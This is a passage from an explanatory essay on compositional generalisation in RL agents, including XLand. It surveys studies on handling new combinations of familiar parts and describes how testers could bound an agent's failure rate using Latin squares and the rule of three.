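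DeepMind also designed the agent's network to handle options separately. One module estimates the value of each option, and the agent switches to an option if its estimated value is higher than that of the whole goal. Stooke and colleagues replaced this module with a simpler design in agents that already lacked another part of the training method, and the 10th-percentile score fell by about another 30%. Some of the agent's ability to handle combinations therefore seems to come from its network design, and an agent with a different network might fail on them more often.

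### New combinations of familiar parts

Compositional generalisation is the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. An agent that learns each combination separately could fail on any combination it hasn't seen, so its failures can have the highest possible order. If it instead learns the parts and a reliable way to combine them, its failures should be mostly low-order.

To test for this ability, researchers keep some combinations out of training. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) requires that the training and test data share no combination of the relevant parts. For example, training might include small objects, cubes and blue objects, but never a small blue cube.

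An agent can have this ability partly built in. In *Compositional Instruction Following with Language Models and Reinforcement Learning*, Cohen, Nangue Tasse and colleagues (2025) trained an agent to pick up objects of six colours and three shapes in a simple grid world. The agent learned nine skills, one for each colour and one for each shape. Each skill was a function that estimated how good each action was. To pick up "a red object that is not a ball", the agent combined the functions for "red" and "ball" by fixed rules: "and" took the lower of two values, "or" took the higher, and "not" reversed a value. A language model learned which skills each instruction needed.

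The agent succeeded in 92% of attempts across 162 tasks, compared with 80% for an agent without built-in composition trained for the same number of steps. The first agent succeeded 98% of the time on each separate skill, so combining skills probably caused some failures that a test of single skills would have missed. None of the 162 tasks involves more than one colour and one shape, so the result doesn't show how well the method handles longer combinations.

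Other networks have to learn the structure from data. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) varied the amount of training data separately from the number of combinations it contained. Vision models improved on new combinations when the data was more diverse, but more data alone wasn't enough. With enough combinations, a model came to represent an image as a sum of separate contributions from the image's parts. Uselis and colleagues prove that a model with this structure can generalise perfectly from a few combinations.

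If an agent's score in the small toy is always the sum of a goal effect, a layout effect and a co-player effect, only 298 independent numbers determine all million scores. A few hundred well-chosen tests would then be enough to work out every score, if we could measure each tested score exactly. If every pair also has its own effect, the scores depend on 29,701 numbers. If every triple does too, they depend on a million, and we can't work out a task's exact score from tests on other tasks.

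Existing models fall between these extremes. The large pretrained vision models that Uselis and colleagues tested did better than chance on new combinations, but not perfectly. *A Survey on Compositional Generalization in Applications* (2023) describes a 2022 study in which fine-tuning larger language models generally did not improve results on new combinations, and sometimes made them worse.

The training method seems to matter as well. Fu and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, found that models trained to imitate correct answers tended to overfit to combinations common in training. Models rewarded for their final answer did better on new combinations, especially complex ones. This is mildly encouraging for agents like XLand's, which also learn from rewards, but the tasks were very different.

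*Factorization Regret mediates compositional generalization in latent space* (Schwarcz, 2026) studies a simple environment where several hidden variables jointly determine what an agent observes. One type of network did worse than it could have because it didn't use the interactions between the variables, and its confidence could become unrelated to its accuracy. Another method learned the interactions through reinforcement learning and could then handle new combinations.

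Results for robots and simulated objects show that the choice of parts matters. *Hierarchical Entity-centric Reinforcement Learning with Factored Subgoal Diffusion* (2026) describes an agent that represents each object separately. The agent needs to see fewer combinations in training as long as it sees enough of each part, but it performs worse as the number of objects grows. A test of every pair of objects could fail to reveal this decline unless the tester also treats the number of objects as a part of the task.

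*Towards Generalizable Robotic Data Flywheel* (2026) reports that a model trained with shadows at the bottom right and the middle left could also handle shadows at the middle right and the bottom left. The same approach didn't work for new combinations of a lamp's position and direction, probably because what the lamp lights up depends on both together, so a new combination can light a scene in a completely new way.

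*AnyGoal* (2026) similarly notes that, for agents that work directly from images, a new combination of familiar parts can produce an image unlike any the agent has seen. XLand's agents also see the world as images, so a sphere and a floor they have each seen before may look unfamiliar together. According to *Relational Structural Causal Models* (2026), there has been relatively little research on how well methods of this kind handle new combinations of whole objects, as opposed to new combinations of their features.

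A tester can check whether low-order failures explain an agent's results without knowing how the agent works. In the small toy, we could run the Latin square, then repeat each failed test with one part changed at a time to find which parts trigger the failure. This gives a list of bad goals, layouts, co-players and pairs, which we can use to predict the agent's failures on other tasks. We then draw 1,000 new tasks at random. If the agent fails only where the list predicts, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.3%, or 3,000 tasks, on the share of tasks with unpredicted failures.
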